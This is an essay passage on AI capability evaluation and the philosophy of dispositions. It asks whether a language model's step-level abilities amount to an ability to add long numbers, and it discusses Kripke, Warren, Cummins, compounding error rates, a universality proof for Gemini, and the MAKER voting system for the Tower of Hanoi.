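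If Jones adds one column of digits a second, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years, she will get through nearly 1.7 billion columns, so she can't finish a sum of two numbers with two billion digits each. But if she were shown the two digits and the carry for any column in that sum, she would write the correct digit and the correct new carry. On Warren's account, having all these column-by-column dispositions, which he calls singular, is the same as having the composite disposition to give the sum.

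This is a reply to the sceptic's second function, which returns 5 for very long numbers. To compute it, Jones would at some point have to notice the numbers' length and abandon the columns, and none of her singular dispositions would lead her to do so. When linked together, those dispositions lead her to the sum. Lane describes Warren's aim as filling out a table with one cell for every pair of numbers. Simple and complex dispositions fill only a small part of the table, and composite dispositions are supposed to fill the rest.

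Linked steps can settle an answer for every pair of numbers, but that answer need not be the sum. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith systematically forgets to carry, so her steps compute addition without carrying, and she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. This is a difficulty for a theory of meaning, because Smith may well mean addition and be getting it wrong. Warren responds by counting only answers that are stable across normal situations, as Berg (2025) explains in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*. A theory of ability doesn't face this difficulty, because Smith can't reliably add two-digit numbers, whatever she means by the plus sign.

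Warren also doesn't need Jones to be able to deliver the two-billion-digit total. He wants to explain which function she means, and her dispositions are enough for that if they single out one answer to each question. In a passage that Lane reproduces, Warren writes of the answer a person is "disposed" to give to any query at all, and he puts "disposed" in quotation marks. The caution is appropriate, because Jones would not produce the total if she tried. A fragile vase may never break, as Kistler's *The Material Mind* notes, but it would break if it fell on a hard floor. By the conditional analysis of ability, Jones can't add those two numbers.

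So composite dispositions are better evidence of what an agent is doing than of what it can accomplish. They are still useful to a tester who applies Harding and Sharadin's definition and needs to know whether a model is attempting the task.

The model that fails at forty digits also differs from Jones. At her pace, a forty-digit sum takes less than a minute. The model prints a complete total without being interrupted, but the total is wrong. Warren introduced composite dispositions for agents who would be right as far as they got but would never finish. Applying the idea to an agent that finishes but makes mistakes along the way requires a separate argument.

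### The steps of one sum

Which steps does an agent need? Take 4,768 + 3,589, whose sum is 8,357.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 9 | 0 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Tens | 6 and 8 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 and 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 and 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Someone who does this on paper uses at least eight primitive abilities:

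1. Line up the numbers at the right and find the units column.
2. Read the two digits in the current column.
3. Recall their sum (8 + 9 = 17, 6 + 8 = 14, 7 + 5 = 12, 4 + 3 = 7).
4. Add the carry, if there is one (14 + 1 = 15, 12 + 1 = 13, 7 + 1 = 8).
5. Write the last digit of the total under the column.
6. If the total has two digits, keep the 1 as a carry.
7. Move one column to the left.
8. Check whether any digits or carry remain, and stop if none do.

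Only two of the eight are additions. The rest are reading, writing, remembering and keeping one's place. Adding numbers of unequal length requires a ninth, which is continuing with the longer number after the shorter one runs out.

The arithmetical part is small. Two digits and a carry can't total more than 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1, and there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible columns. A teacher could check all 200 in an afternoon and would then know how a pupil responds to any column of any sum. Warren's proposal is attractive because a short list of responses generates answers to infinitely many questions.

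Keeping one's place in addition is easy on paper, where the next column is always immediately to the left, but harder to spell out as a procedure. Saint Louis University's *Addition of two whole numbers*, which sets out the procedure for a computer, begins by setting a column index and the carry to 0. In each column, the program starts from the carry and adds each number's digit, unless the index has gone past that number's leading digit. An agent that keeps such an index in its head has to count columns, and counting from 9 to 10 or from 99 to 100 already involves a carry.

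What counts as one step also depends on the agent. Reading a digit is a basic step for Jones, but GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, so picking out the middle one may itself be a small task.

A model that answers all hundred single-digit sums correctly has demonstrated only one of the eight primitive abilities. The shifted columns and mishandled carries that Bie and colleagues found in long sums mostly come from failures of the other seven. An engineer who credits the model with "all the primitive abilities" because of its single-digit sums has therefore overlooked the ones most likely to fail.

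### Cummins on explaining a capacity

Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) gives the standard account of how a complex capacity depends on simpler ones. Cummins argued that when biologists and psychologists ascribe a function to part of a system, they help to explain how the whole system does something. For example, saying that the heart's function is to pump blood helps to explain how the body circulates blood. The prevailing view had been that such statements explain why the heart is there.

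In a functional analysis, an investigator breaks a complex capacity down into simpler ones. Exercising the simpler capacities in a programmed way amounts to exercising the complex one. Cummins uses "programmed" to mean only that a flow chart or program could specify how the simpler capacities are organised. His example is an assembly line, where each worker or machine can do one or two simple tasks, and doing these tasks in the right arrangement produces a finished product.

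Long addition fits this pattern well. The table above is in effect a functional analysis of one use of the capacity to add, and it explains how someone who has memorised only single-digit sums can produce a four-digit total.

However, the explanation starts from a capacity that the system is already known to have. We see the products leaving the factory and ask how the factory makes them. It is risky to reason the other way, from simple abilities to a complex one they could produce. Suppose a company has planned an assembly line and hired all the workers for it, but nobody has built the line. Each worker can do a task, and the tasks would yield a car if they were arranged as planned. The company could soon be able to make cars, but it would be false to tell a customer that it already can.

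According to Cummins, an analysis of a complex capacity explains more when the simple capacities it relies on are much less sophisticated and different in kind. The wider that gap is, the more elaborate the program needed to close it. Explaining the capacity to add four-digit numbers by the capacity to add three-digit numbers would require very little program, but it would leave most of the ability unexplained. Explaining it by single-digit sums, reading and writing accounts for far more, by attributing most of the achievement to how these simple capacities are organised. A system without that organisation therefore lacks a large part of the capacity.

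A functional analysis therefore supports saying that a system has an ability only when the system already runs the program. It also indicates which system runs it. The person does if her own habits take her from column to column, while the model and scaffold do so together if the scaffold sends the model one column at a time.

### Pavese on know-how

Carlotta Pavese writes about know-how, which intellectualists hold is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their view, a woman who knows how to swim knows of a particular way of moving that it is a way for her to swim. An obvious objection is that a beginner can know such a fact and still sink. She can learn it by believing her teacher when he points to another swimmer and correctly tells her that this is a way for her to swim.

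Intellectualists usually reply that the beginner doesn't think of that way of moving in a practical manner. In *Practical Senses* (2015), Pavese tries to explain what makes a way of thinking practical, using the computer program as her model. A program presents a task as a series of operations that the machine can already perform. A machine with built-in multiplication needs one instruction to multiply two numbers, while a machine that can only add needs a longer program that adds repeatedly. Whether a text works as a program for the task therefore depends on what the machine can already do. Similarly, a person who grasps a task practically has it broken down into parts she can already perform.

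This account helps explain why the same instructions can be very useful to one agent and useless to another. A pupil who can find the tens column can use the instruction "Add the tens column and carry if necessary." For a pupil who can't, it is only a true description of what to do, much like the teacher's remark at the pool.

Of the three theories, Pavese's comes closest to supporting the view that an agent has something more by virtue of having simple abilities and a program. But it supports crediting the agent only with know-how, and only if the agent itself possesses the program. Instructions that remain in a manual or in an evaluator's head give the agent no know-how. An agent may also know how to do something without being able to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in 2001, argue that a master pianist who loses both arms in a car accident still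 knows how to play the piano, though she plainly can't play it.

### From each step to the whole task

In all these cases, people are tempted to think that if an agent can perform every kind of step a task requires, and there is an algorithm that orders such steps so that they always produce the correct result, then the agent can do the task.

In this form the inference proves too much, because "can" would no longer distinguish one agent from another. Since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, mathematicians have known that a few elementary operations, such as reading a symbol, replacing it and moving one square along a tape, are enough to carry out any algorithm. A seven-year-old can do each of these. The inference would therefore imply that the child can do anything a computer can do, from forecasting the weather to breaking weak ciphers, and that so can any language model that copies symbols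 accurately.

The conclusion does follow from a stronger premise. Suppose the agent would make the correct next entry on any partly finished page that the algorithm might lead to, and would stop when the page was finished. Then its first entry is correct. If its first ten entries are correct, the page is one that the algorithm leads to, so the eleventh is correct too, and so on to the end. The agent will reach the right total as long as it begins, nothing interrupts it, and its dispositions don't change along the way.

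The two premises need different tests. Asking a model for 8 + 9 with nothing else in the prompt tests the weaker one. To test the stronger one, a tester would give the model a forty-digit sum with seventeen columns already done and see whether it writes the eighteenth digit in the right place, with the right carry. The saved versions of Olmo that Dalton compared finished sums more accurately when the final version had written the beginning. How well a model performs the next step can therefore depend on the work already written, which a test of isolated steps can't detect.

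Guardo's description of Warren's view is closer to the stronger premise, because each singular disposition is a disposition to carry out a given step of the algorithm, including writing each digit to the left of the previous one. The definition of a composite disposition needs the word "linked", because without it anyone with the child's three abilities would have a composite disposition to compute everything.

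### Four ways to have an algorithm

People who say that a model "has" an algorithm for addition may mean that the algorithm exists, that the model knows it, that the model is disposed to follow it, or that somebody could tell it to the model. The game of Nim helps separate these claims. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last match wins. In 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton published a method that wins from any winnable position. The player writes the size of each heap in binary and makes a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of three, four and five matches, which are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Taking two matches from the heap of three changes 011 to 001, which leaves no 1s in that column.

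In 1900, Bouton's algorithm existed in the sense that a mathematical truth exists before anyone proves it, and every step was easy for people who could write numbers in binary. Still, it would be strange to say that they could all play perfect Nim. At most, they could win in the sense that Lizzie can win by pressing the right one of her hundred buttons. An evaluator who argues that a model can add because it can perform each step of long addition has shown at most that it can add in this same sense.

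Someone who has read Bouton's article *knows* the algorithm and can recite it, but she may still convert the numbers incorrectly during a game, or not think to convert them at all. Similarly, a model may describe long addition correctly and then get the sum wrong. Kripke's example of counting marbles suggests why reciting an instruction is not enough. Someone who knows an instruction still has to apply it, and if applying it always meant consulting a further instruction, she would never act. At some point, the agent must respond correctly to its situation without consulting another instruction.

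A practised player looks at the heaps, does the conversion without a reminder and makes the move. She is *disposed to follow* the algorithm, and anyone would say that she can win. Knowledge may not be necessary, since a pocket calculator is disposed to go through the steps of addition and presumably knows nothing. This makes machines easier to test, because a tester can look for the disposition without first deciding what the machine understands.

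A model's disposition to follow an algorithm can be present but masked, just as a vase in bubble wrap is still fragile. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, the model was told to write just the answer, so it couldn't write out the columns even if it otherwise would have. Failure under that instruction is good evidence about what the model can do when it answers directly, but much weaker evidence about whether it would follow the algorithm without that instruction.

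The last case is a child who has never heard of Nim but could learn Bouton's method in an hour. That distinguishes her from a cat, but it supports only the claim that she could learn to win, or could win with the instructions beside her. Kistler observes that every French citizen over eighteen is potentially president of the republic, but this potential doesn't give any of them the powers of the office.

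How close the child is to being able to win depends on how much she would have to be told. A player who needs only the reminder "think in binary" is much closer than one who needs someone to dictate each conversion and does little more than move the matches. Similarly, the engineer's claim that a model can add forty-digit numbers is justified if the model sets out the columns and works through them by itself when nothing prevents it. If someone else has to supply the order of the steps, the engineer has shown only that the model could be part of a system that adds.

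## What the idealisations assume and what critics object to

Jones would die before she finished adding two numbers of two billion digits each. Accounts on which she can in principle add any numbers have to set aside that fact and several others. *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions* (Båve, 2019) lists the reasons philosophers have given why someone who understands a word may still not respond as expected, including finite capacities, inattention, fatigue, intoxication, confusion, reasons for doubting the answer, and neurons that fail to fire. For long addition, five limits matter most.

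| Limit | What an account gains by assuming it away | Rough counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent can take in numbers of any length and keep its place | The amount of text the model can process at once |
| Lifespan | The agent reaches the last column of every sum | A cap on the length of an answer |
| Attention | The thousandth column gets as much care as the first | Accuracy that falls as the text grows |
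| Error | The steps lead to the sum and not to some other total | Slips in carrying or alignment |
| Willingness to continue | The agent doesn't stop, guess or change the subject | Refusals and answers that break off early |

Without the assumptions about memory, lifespan and willingness, Jones gives no answer to the longest sums. Without the assumption about error, she gives wrong answers, even to some short sums. The model that fails at forty digits has plenty of memory, finishes in seconds and doesn't refuse, so whether it can "in principle" add such numbers depends almost entirely on whether we may disregard its errors.

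### Competence and performance

Linguistics has a well-known precedent for disregarding factors that interfere with using an ability. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands on particular occasions. A theory of competence describes an ideal speaker who has no memory limits, never gets distracted and makes no slips.

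English grammar lets a speaker put one clause inside another, as in "the mouse the cat chased escaped". Doing so again gives "the mouse the cat the dog bit chased escaped", which most people can't follow when they first hear it. The usual explanation is that they know the rule but run out of memory. This is plausible because the same people can work the sentence out with a pencil and some time, without being taught more grammar.

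Jones's trouble with sums too long to do in her head is similar, since she can do many of them on paper. Harding and Sharadin's account of ability relies on the same distinction. But Chomsky denied that competence is a kind of ability. A person may lose the ability to speak English after a brain injury and later regain it without relearning the language. He concluded that the knowledge survives the injury, so the person is competent in English even while unable to speak it. So even if a model had competence in adding numbers, the bookkeeper would still need to know whether it can add them.

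Kripke remarked in a footnote that competence in this sense is normative. To classify an answer as a performance error, we must first know which rule the speaker is following, and that is what his sceptic asks about.

### What Jones would do with a bigger brain

One reply to the sceptic is that Jones would give the right total for any two numbers if she lived long enough and could hold them in her mind. Kripke considers what he himself would answer "if my brain had been stuffed with sufficient extra matter". He doubts that anybody knows what a person with such a brain would do.

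One could remove the doubt by adding that Jones would go on using "plus" as she had always meant it. Then she would give the sum if she had meant addition, but she would answer 5 if she had meant quus, even with the same brain and the same long life. The claim about what she would do is true only because of what she meant, and the sceptic had asked what fact about her determines that.

Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, replies that this argument is incomplete. It shows that the account is circular if ideal conditions can be described only as the conditions in which Jones answers correctly. Kripke never proves that no other description is possible. He says only that a little experimentation will show that looking for one is futile.

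An obvious candidate is that Jones has an unlimited life and an unlimited supply of paper and pencils. This isn't circular, because it doesn't mention addition. But Guardo points out in the later paper on Warren that some people have incorrigible tendencies to make mistakes, which paper and pencils don't cure, so the idealisation doesn't guarantee that Jones would give the sum. A suitably enlarged brain might cure them, but Jones doesn't have one. Guardo compares this to a diamond cup that would break if someone gave it the structure of ordinary glass and then struck it, which has no bearing on how fragile the cup is now.

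### Limits that belong to the agent

C. B. Martin and John Heil proposed a different defence in 1998, which doesn't require imagining a bigger brain. Just as a vase in bubble wrap is still fragile, perhaps Jones is disposed to give the sum of any two numbers and something merely masks the disposition, stopping it from showing. They also appealed to *finks*, which remove a disposition before it can show itself. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) illustrates the difference with a household fire that could burn down the building. A heat detector that drops steel plates around the fireplace masks the fire's disposition to spread, while one that turns on a sprinkler acts as a fink, because it puts the fire out and so removes the disposition.

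Handfield and Bird object that plates and sprinklers are outside the fire, whereas much of what stops people from adding correctly is inside them. A sudden noise may make someone forget to carry a digit, but they may also forget in silence, with plenty of paper and coffee.

Some critics argue that a permanent internal obstacle removes a disposition rather than masking it. Joon is lactose intolerant, but he adds lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, to his milk. The enzyme masks his intolerance without removing it. Jim's body makes the same enzyme, so he isn't lactose intolerant, not even in a permanently masked way. By the same reasoning, if Saul's own make-up permanently prevents him from adding very long numbers, he has no disposition to add them.

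Michael Fara defended a partial exception. If drinking milk protects someone's stomach from lemons for a while, the person still has the disposition to get a stomach ache from them, even though the milk is now inside. Handfield and Bird aren't convinced, but they grant the point for the sake of argument. It would allow a drunk Saul to keep his disposition to add. It doesn't help with his inability to hold twenty-digit numbers in his head, because that is permanent, and Fara accepts that a permanent internal change removes a disposition. Handfield and Bird think the argument also applies to capacities, although ascribing a capacity is a weaker claim. (A person may be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke.)

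One reply to Handfield and Bird uses the example of a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display. The calculator can't show an eleven-digit total, but perhaps its processor can add any two numbers and the calculator is limited only by its display and memory. Likewise, part of Saul's brain may carry out addition, while his poor memory lies elsewhere. Handfield and Bird answer that long addition repeats one small step and needs memory to connect the repetitions, so what remains without memory may not be able to add multi-digit numbers at all. They also ask why the processor alone should determine what the whole calculator is disposed to do.

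Their argument has fairly clear implications for language models in two cases. When a model answers directly, its mistakes come from its weights, which are internal and stay the same until someone retrains it. It therefore lacks the ability to add forty-digit numbers this way, rather than having an ability that something masks. The instruction to write just the answer is external and easy to remove, so it can still count as masking the model's ability to do written addition.

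Trained refusals, which Harding and Sharadin treat as masks, are harder to classify on this view because they too come from the weights. They are a permanent feature of the model but interfere only under some prompts, so it is reasonable to say that the model still has the capacity.

Handfield and Bird also stress the need to specify which object has the disposition. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but the system made up of the pile, rods that can stop the reaction and a mechanism that drops them in time is not. The same distinction applies to a model and a product that puts the model behind a filter.

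### Why some conditions should count more than others

Suppose that Jones would always answer with the sum under some conditions, but would sometimes say something else under others, such as extreme tiredness. Guardo asks why her dispositions for the first conditions determine what she means by "plus" and those for the second don't. Jones has both dispositions now, even while she is wide awake, just as someone may be disposed to agree to a polite request and to refuse the same request when it is rude. Guardo calls this the privilege argument.

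It is circular to reply that Jones gives the right answers when she is rested, because 125 is the right answer to her question only if she means addition, which is what the account was meant to explain. Calling the favoured conditions "ideal" doesn't help much either, because "ideal" can be defined in many ways and the choice of definition has to be justified.

A more promising reply appeals to standard conditions, the ones in which people usually speak. But Jones can complete only a finite range of sums in those conditions, so a defender needs Warren's composite dispositions to cover the rest. Guardo doubts that these deserve any priority. Having only a composite disposition to give a total is like having the bricks for a house but not the house. If Jones would get some long sum wrong, it is hard to see why the separate steps should count for more than the answer she would give.

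Guardo insists that this is a normal demand of a theory. Neuroscientists who locate general knowledge in the neocortex can say what is special about that region, partly from studies of patients with brain damage. Handfield and Bird, who raise a similar problem, suggest that an evolutionary account of what parts of the brain are for might supply the missing explanation. This is probably the best reply available, but Guardo expects it to fail as well. Even if evolution did single out certain conditions, one would still have to explain why Jones ought to give the answer she gives under them.

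### Berg's case against Warren's conditions

Warren's theory accounts for mistakes. Jones means addition if she is disposed to give the sum and this disposition is general and stable across normal situations. A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside her interferes with how her mind works. A disposition is *general* if she acts on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind. Her answer is *stable* if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes more independent attempts. Forgetting to carry in the seventeenth column is a mistake because she would nearly always carry there in normal situations.

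Berg finds a problem with each condition. We can't know what is normal without knowing what counts as interference. Jones would answer differently without oxygen, so one could ask why oxygen doesn't count as interfering with her thinking. Warren refers to the conditions in which human minds evolved, which included oxygen. Berg isn't sure how persuasive this is but doesn't press the objection.

Generality depends on how one groups situations. Someone who nearly always uses "bank" for a financial institution can still sometimes use it for the side of a river without making a mistake. The sceptic can suggest that Jones likewise meant a different function by "plus" when she gave odd answers to sums. Counting all her uses of the word together assumes that she meant the same thing each time.

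Berg's objection to stability uses a function that depends on how many times Jones has attempted 68 + 57. It gives 5 on every prime-numbered attempt and 125 on the rest. Jones always says 125, so she departs from this function on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. But primes become rarer, falling from 25 percent of the first 100 numbers to less than 8 percent of the first million, and their share approaches zero. By Warren's definition, her answers are therefore as stable for this function as for addition. Berg took the idea from *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (Guardo 2023), which argues that the sceptic can question Jones's next answer even to a sum she has already done many times.

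Berg's main objection is that Warren tries to exclude errors when he needs to explain what makes them errors. Warren admits that some mistakes may still occur in normal situations. But if Jones's dispositions in those situations determine what she means, there is no standard left by which her answers could be wrong. Berg imagines someone who knows that elms and beeches are different trees but regularly calls both "elms". Warren's theory implies that this person means "elm or beech" by "elm", and is therefore correct to call a beech an elm.

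Båve had already suggested avoiding many of these difficulties by requiring less of the speaker. Båve thinks that requiring speakers to be able to give the sum of any two numbers is as implausible as saying that people understand "prime" only if they can tell of every number whether it is prime. Instead, understanding a word should consist in accepting something obvious. For "and", it is enough that people immediately infer "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green" when they consider the inference and have no reason against making it. Occasional neural failures don't matter as long as people do this often enough. The proposal leaves far less room for error, though Berg could still ask what makes the immediate inference the correct one.

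### What changes when an evaluator chooses the task

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to capability. An evaluator testing whether a model can add stipulates that the target function is addition, and arithmetic determines which totals are correct. It doesn't matter whether the model means addition by the plus sign, or means anything at all. The strange functions of Kripke and Berg aren't a problem here either, because the evaluator can mark 5 as a wrong answer to 68 + 57 without finding any fact about the model that makes it wrong.

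An evaluator, however, can't use Båve's solution. A theory of meaning can require less of the speaker because someone can understand addition without being able to carry out long additions. But the evaluator wants to know whether a model can carry them out, and a model might accept every obvious truth about addition and still get forty-digit sums wrong.

Circularity returns if the evaluator defines good conditions by their results. For example, it would be trivial to say that a model can add forty-digit numbers in all runs in which it makes no slips, because every model that ever succeeds can do so in that sense.

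The privilege argument also applies to AI evaluation, where it has a reasonable answer. As Harding and Sharadin suggest, an evaluator can choose the conditions to suit the purpose of the test, which isn't possible in a theory of meaning. The evaluator bases that choice on what people will do with the model, not on whether the model succeeds.

Evaluators need to decide on the conditions before they see the results. Suppose a model gets 43 percent of forty-digit sums right regardless of how the question is worded, and an evaluator tries fifty prompts, each on five new sums. Any one prompt has about a 1.5 percent chance of getting all five right (0.43 to the fifth power), so there is about a 52 percent chance that at least one of the fifty will. An evaluator who then reported that the model can add under "suitable conditions" would be describing a coincidence, which testing the winning prompt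 on new sums would quickly reveal.

### The cost of assuming no error

Ignoring a small effect is often harmless. A physicist can ignore air resistance when a steel ball falls one metre and still get nearly the right answer. But in a long calculation, ignoring a very small chance of error at each step can make the predicted result completely wrong.

If each step is correct with probability r and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are correct is r to the power n.

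| Reliability of each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99.9 percent of its steps right would usually count as excellent at them, yet it completes a 1,000-step task only 37 percent of the time. If it made a tenth as many errors, it would succeed 90 percent of the time.

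A forty-digit sum needs about 280 steps, at seven per column. An agent that is 99 percent reliable on each step would get 6 percent of such sums right, and one that is 99.9 percent reliable would get 76 percent. Telling these two agents apart by testing individual steps takes many trials, because the weaker one has a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake.

The independence of errors is also an idealisation. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine runs in ten but gets 1 percent of its steps wrong on the other. Its average reliability is 99.9 percent per step, but because its errors all fall in a few bad runs, it completes 1,000 steps about 90 percent of the time, more often than it would if its errors were independent. If steps instead become less reliable as the task goes on, the agent completes the task less often than independence would predict, which is one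 possible reason for the steep collapse that Hou and colleagues measured.

Agents can also correct themselves. If Jones notices and repairs nine out of ten of her slips, her accuracy rises from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Noticing slips is then an important part of her ability to add, although it wasn't among the eight primitive abilities. A vote among repeated attempts can also remove errors, but someone has to organise the vote.

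The same arithmetic shows that lifespan is not the only thing preventing Jones from adding her two billion columns correctly. Even if she lived long enough to finish and made only one uncorrected mistake per million columns, she would make about 2,000 mistakes, and her chance of getting the right total would be effectively zero. The claim that she could do the sum "given enough time" therefore also assumes that she never makes a mistake, and that assumption contributes much more to the claim than the extra time does.

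### Removing an obstacle or supplying the ability

Some idealisations are plainly acceptable. Jones can still add when she has no pencil, so an evaluator can assume she has one. One can separate acceptable idealisations from the others by asking whether the assumption removes an obstacle to an ability the agent already has or supplies part of that ability.

Guardo gives the example of an old radio that is tuned to one station and switched off. We could say that it can receive a different station in ideal conditions if those conditions include the right tuning, but then they include part of what the radio itself was supposed to have. Switching the radio on is different, because that only lets it receive the station it is already tuned to. Ideal conditions should help an agent show a disposition, and Guardo accuses Kripke of confusing this with helping it acquire one when he counts the extra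 brain matter among the ideal conditions.

A practical way to apply the test is to make the same assumption about an agent that clearly lacks the ability and ask whether that agent would now succeed. A child who can copy digits but has never learned to add still can't add when given paper, silence and unlimited time, so these conditions don't supply the ability. The same child can get the right total with a calculator, because the calculator supplies nearly all of the ability.

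If we assume that no errors occur, a pupil who knows the method but slips in every second column counts as perfect, and so does a model that gets one sum in a thousand right. The assumption makes good and bad adders equal by granting them the accuracy that distinguishes them. It is acceptable only for errors with an outside cause that one could remove, such as a sudden noise or a fault in the software that copies out the answer.

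The other limits in the table are harder to classify. Unwillingness is usually an obstacle, since telling a model to continue to the last column doesn't help it with any of the columns. Poor attention may be an obstacle, as when the room is noisy, or one of the agent's own shortcomings, as when its concentration is always poor.

For memory, the answer depends on how the agent gets more of it. Writing things down on paper doesn't change Jones herself. Guardo doubts that a brain could take in a large amount of extra matter without a drastic reorganisation, and says it wouldn't be like connecting a new printer to a computer. A similar distinction applies to models. If an operator raises the cap on answer length and the model stays as accurate as before, the cap was an obstacle. If developers have to retrain the model before it can use the extra room, the retraining may supply some of the ability.

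One weakness of the test is that somebody has to choose the comparison agent. If that agent is a child who knows how to carry but loses track when adding mentally, the child would succeed once given paper, and one could wrongly conclude that the paper supplied the ability. The comparison agent must therefore lack the ability for some reason other than the limit in question, and judging that takes some prior idea of what the ability is. The result may also be a matter of degree. A reminder to carry may be all that a forgetful pupil needs, but it doesn't help a child who has never heard of carrying. For a child who has learned what carrying is but not when to do it, the reminder both removes an obstacle and supplies a little of the method.

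## When the procedure comes from outside the model

Reminding a model to carry digits when adding supplies a small part of the method. Software that shows the model one column at a time supplies much more, and in the extreme case, the software supplies everything except one trivial operation.

### The trivialisation problem

Engineers can build any digital circuit from a single kind of part, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Nine of these gates can add two binary digits and a carry. A forty-digit number takes up to 133 binary digits, so about 1,200 correctly wired gates can add any two forty-digit numbers.

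Anyone who can tell whether two marks are both 1 can do what a NAND gate does. If having the primitive abilities were enough to have every capability built from them, that person could do anything a computer can, and so could the seven-year-old who can read and replace symbols on a tape. This is the trivialisation problem. An account that credits every system with every computable capability is useless to an evaluator, who wants to know how systems differ. Circuits made of the same gates differ in their wiring, and the same 1,200 gates in another arrangement would do something else or nothing useful.

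The problem remains even if only larger steps, such as adding a whole column, count as primitive. An agent that adds on paper still has to read, write and move along the page, and those are the only operations a Turing machine needs.

### A proof that a language model is a universal computer

There is a proof of this kind about a real model, so the problem is not just hypothetical. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved that, under stated conditions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is a universal computer, a machine that can carry out any computation given the right program and enough memory.

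The proof relies on Lag systems, a simple kind of computer that Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it finds the rule that matches the symbols at the front of the string, adds the rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. If every rule just copies the first symbol, ABC becomes BCA and then CAB. The string rotates, so every symbol eventually reaches the front, where a rule can change it.

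Schuurmans and colleagues built a Lag system with 2,027 rules that imitates a known universal machine, and wrote a single prompt that got Gemini to apply every rule correctly. Because they removed the randomness from sampling, Gemini will always apply a rule correctly if it has done so once, so errors do not build up over a long computation. This evidence is unusually strong, since testers can rarely check every step a model might have to take.

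The proof left the model's weights unchanged and, unlike an earlier proof, used no separate program to interpret the model's answers. But the loop that runs the model does more than it would in ordinary use, where software adds each new token directly after the text that the model has just processed. In the proof, the string can be far longer than the model can process at once, and the loop shows the model a small window at the front and adds the output to the far end. The loop also stores the string, which may grow without limit, and lets the model output two symbols where a rule requires it. If the model could output only one symbol at a time, the string could not grow during the computation, and the system would not be fully universal.

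Typing a sum into a chat window does not involve any of this. To add two numbers the way the proof describes, a user would have to write the problem as a program for a tiny universal machine and wait through a very large number of steps. Whether the program did addition or played chess, Gemini would only find which of the 2,027 rules applies. The system would be just as universal if a printed table with 2,027 rows replaced Gemini.

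So the proof shows that a language model running in such a loop could in principle compute anything computable. It doesn't show that Gemini is able to add or do any other particular task, because the table would pass the same test.

### A million moves, one call at a time

A more practical experiment gave a model steps that belong to a recognisable task, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 discs take 1,048,575.

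*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that calls a language model separately for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software copies into the next call.

A strategy for an even number of discs can be very short. The player alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. Someone who sees the discs and knows the last move can apply this without knowing how far the puzzle has progressed.

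The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small OpenAI model with no special training in long reasoning. Its error rate on typical answers was on the order of one in a thousand. That is very good for one move, but it would mean about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times, treats the answers as votes, and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other.

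Suppose that only two answers ever occur, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p, and that the votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and reverse every vote in it, so that the wrong answer ends k ahead instead. The original sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, and the reversed one contains k more wrong votes than right ones, so the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. This is true of every such sequence, so it also gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. The probability that the vote settles a step correctly is therefore

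1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the odds of a correct decision at each step are 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1. But there are 1,048,575 steps, so the expected number of wrong decisions is about 1.08, and the chance of a perfect solution is only about 34 percent. Requiring a lead of four multiplies the odds by 99, which lowers the expected number of wrong decisions to about 0.01 and raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 99 percent.

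| Reliability of one answer | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 98% |
| 99% | practically 0 | 34% | 99% | practically 100% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

*Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error*

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes for each move, and MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. Even a model that gets one move in ten wrong would probably finish, given about ten votes per move. The reliability of the whole system is therefore weak evidence of the reliability of the model inside it.

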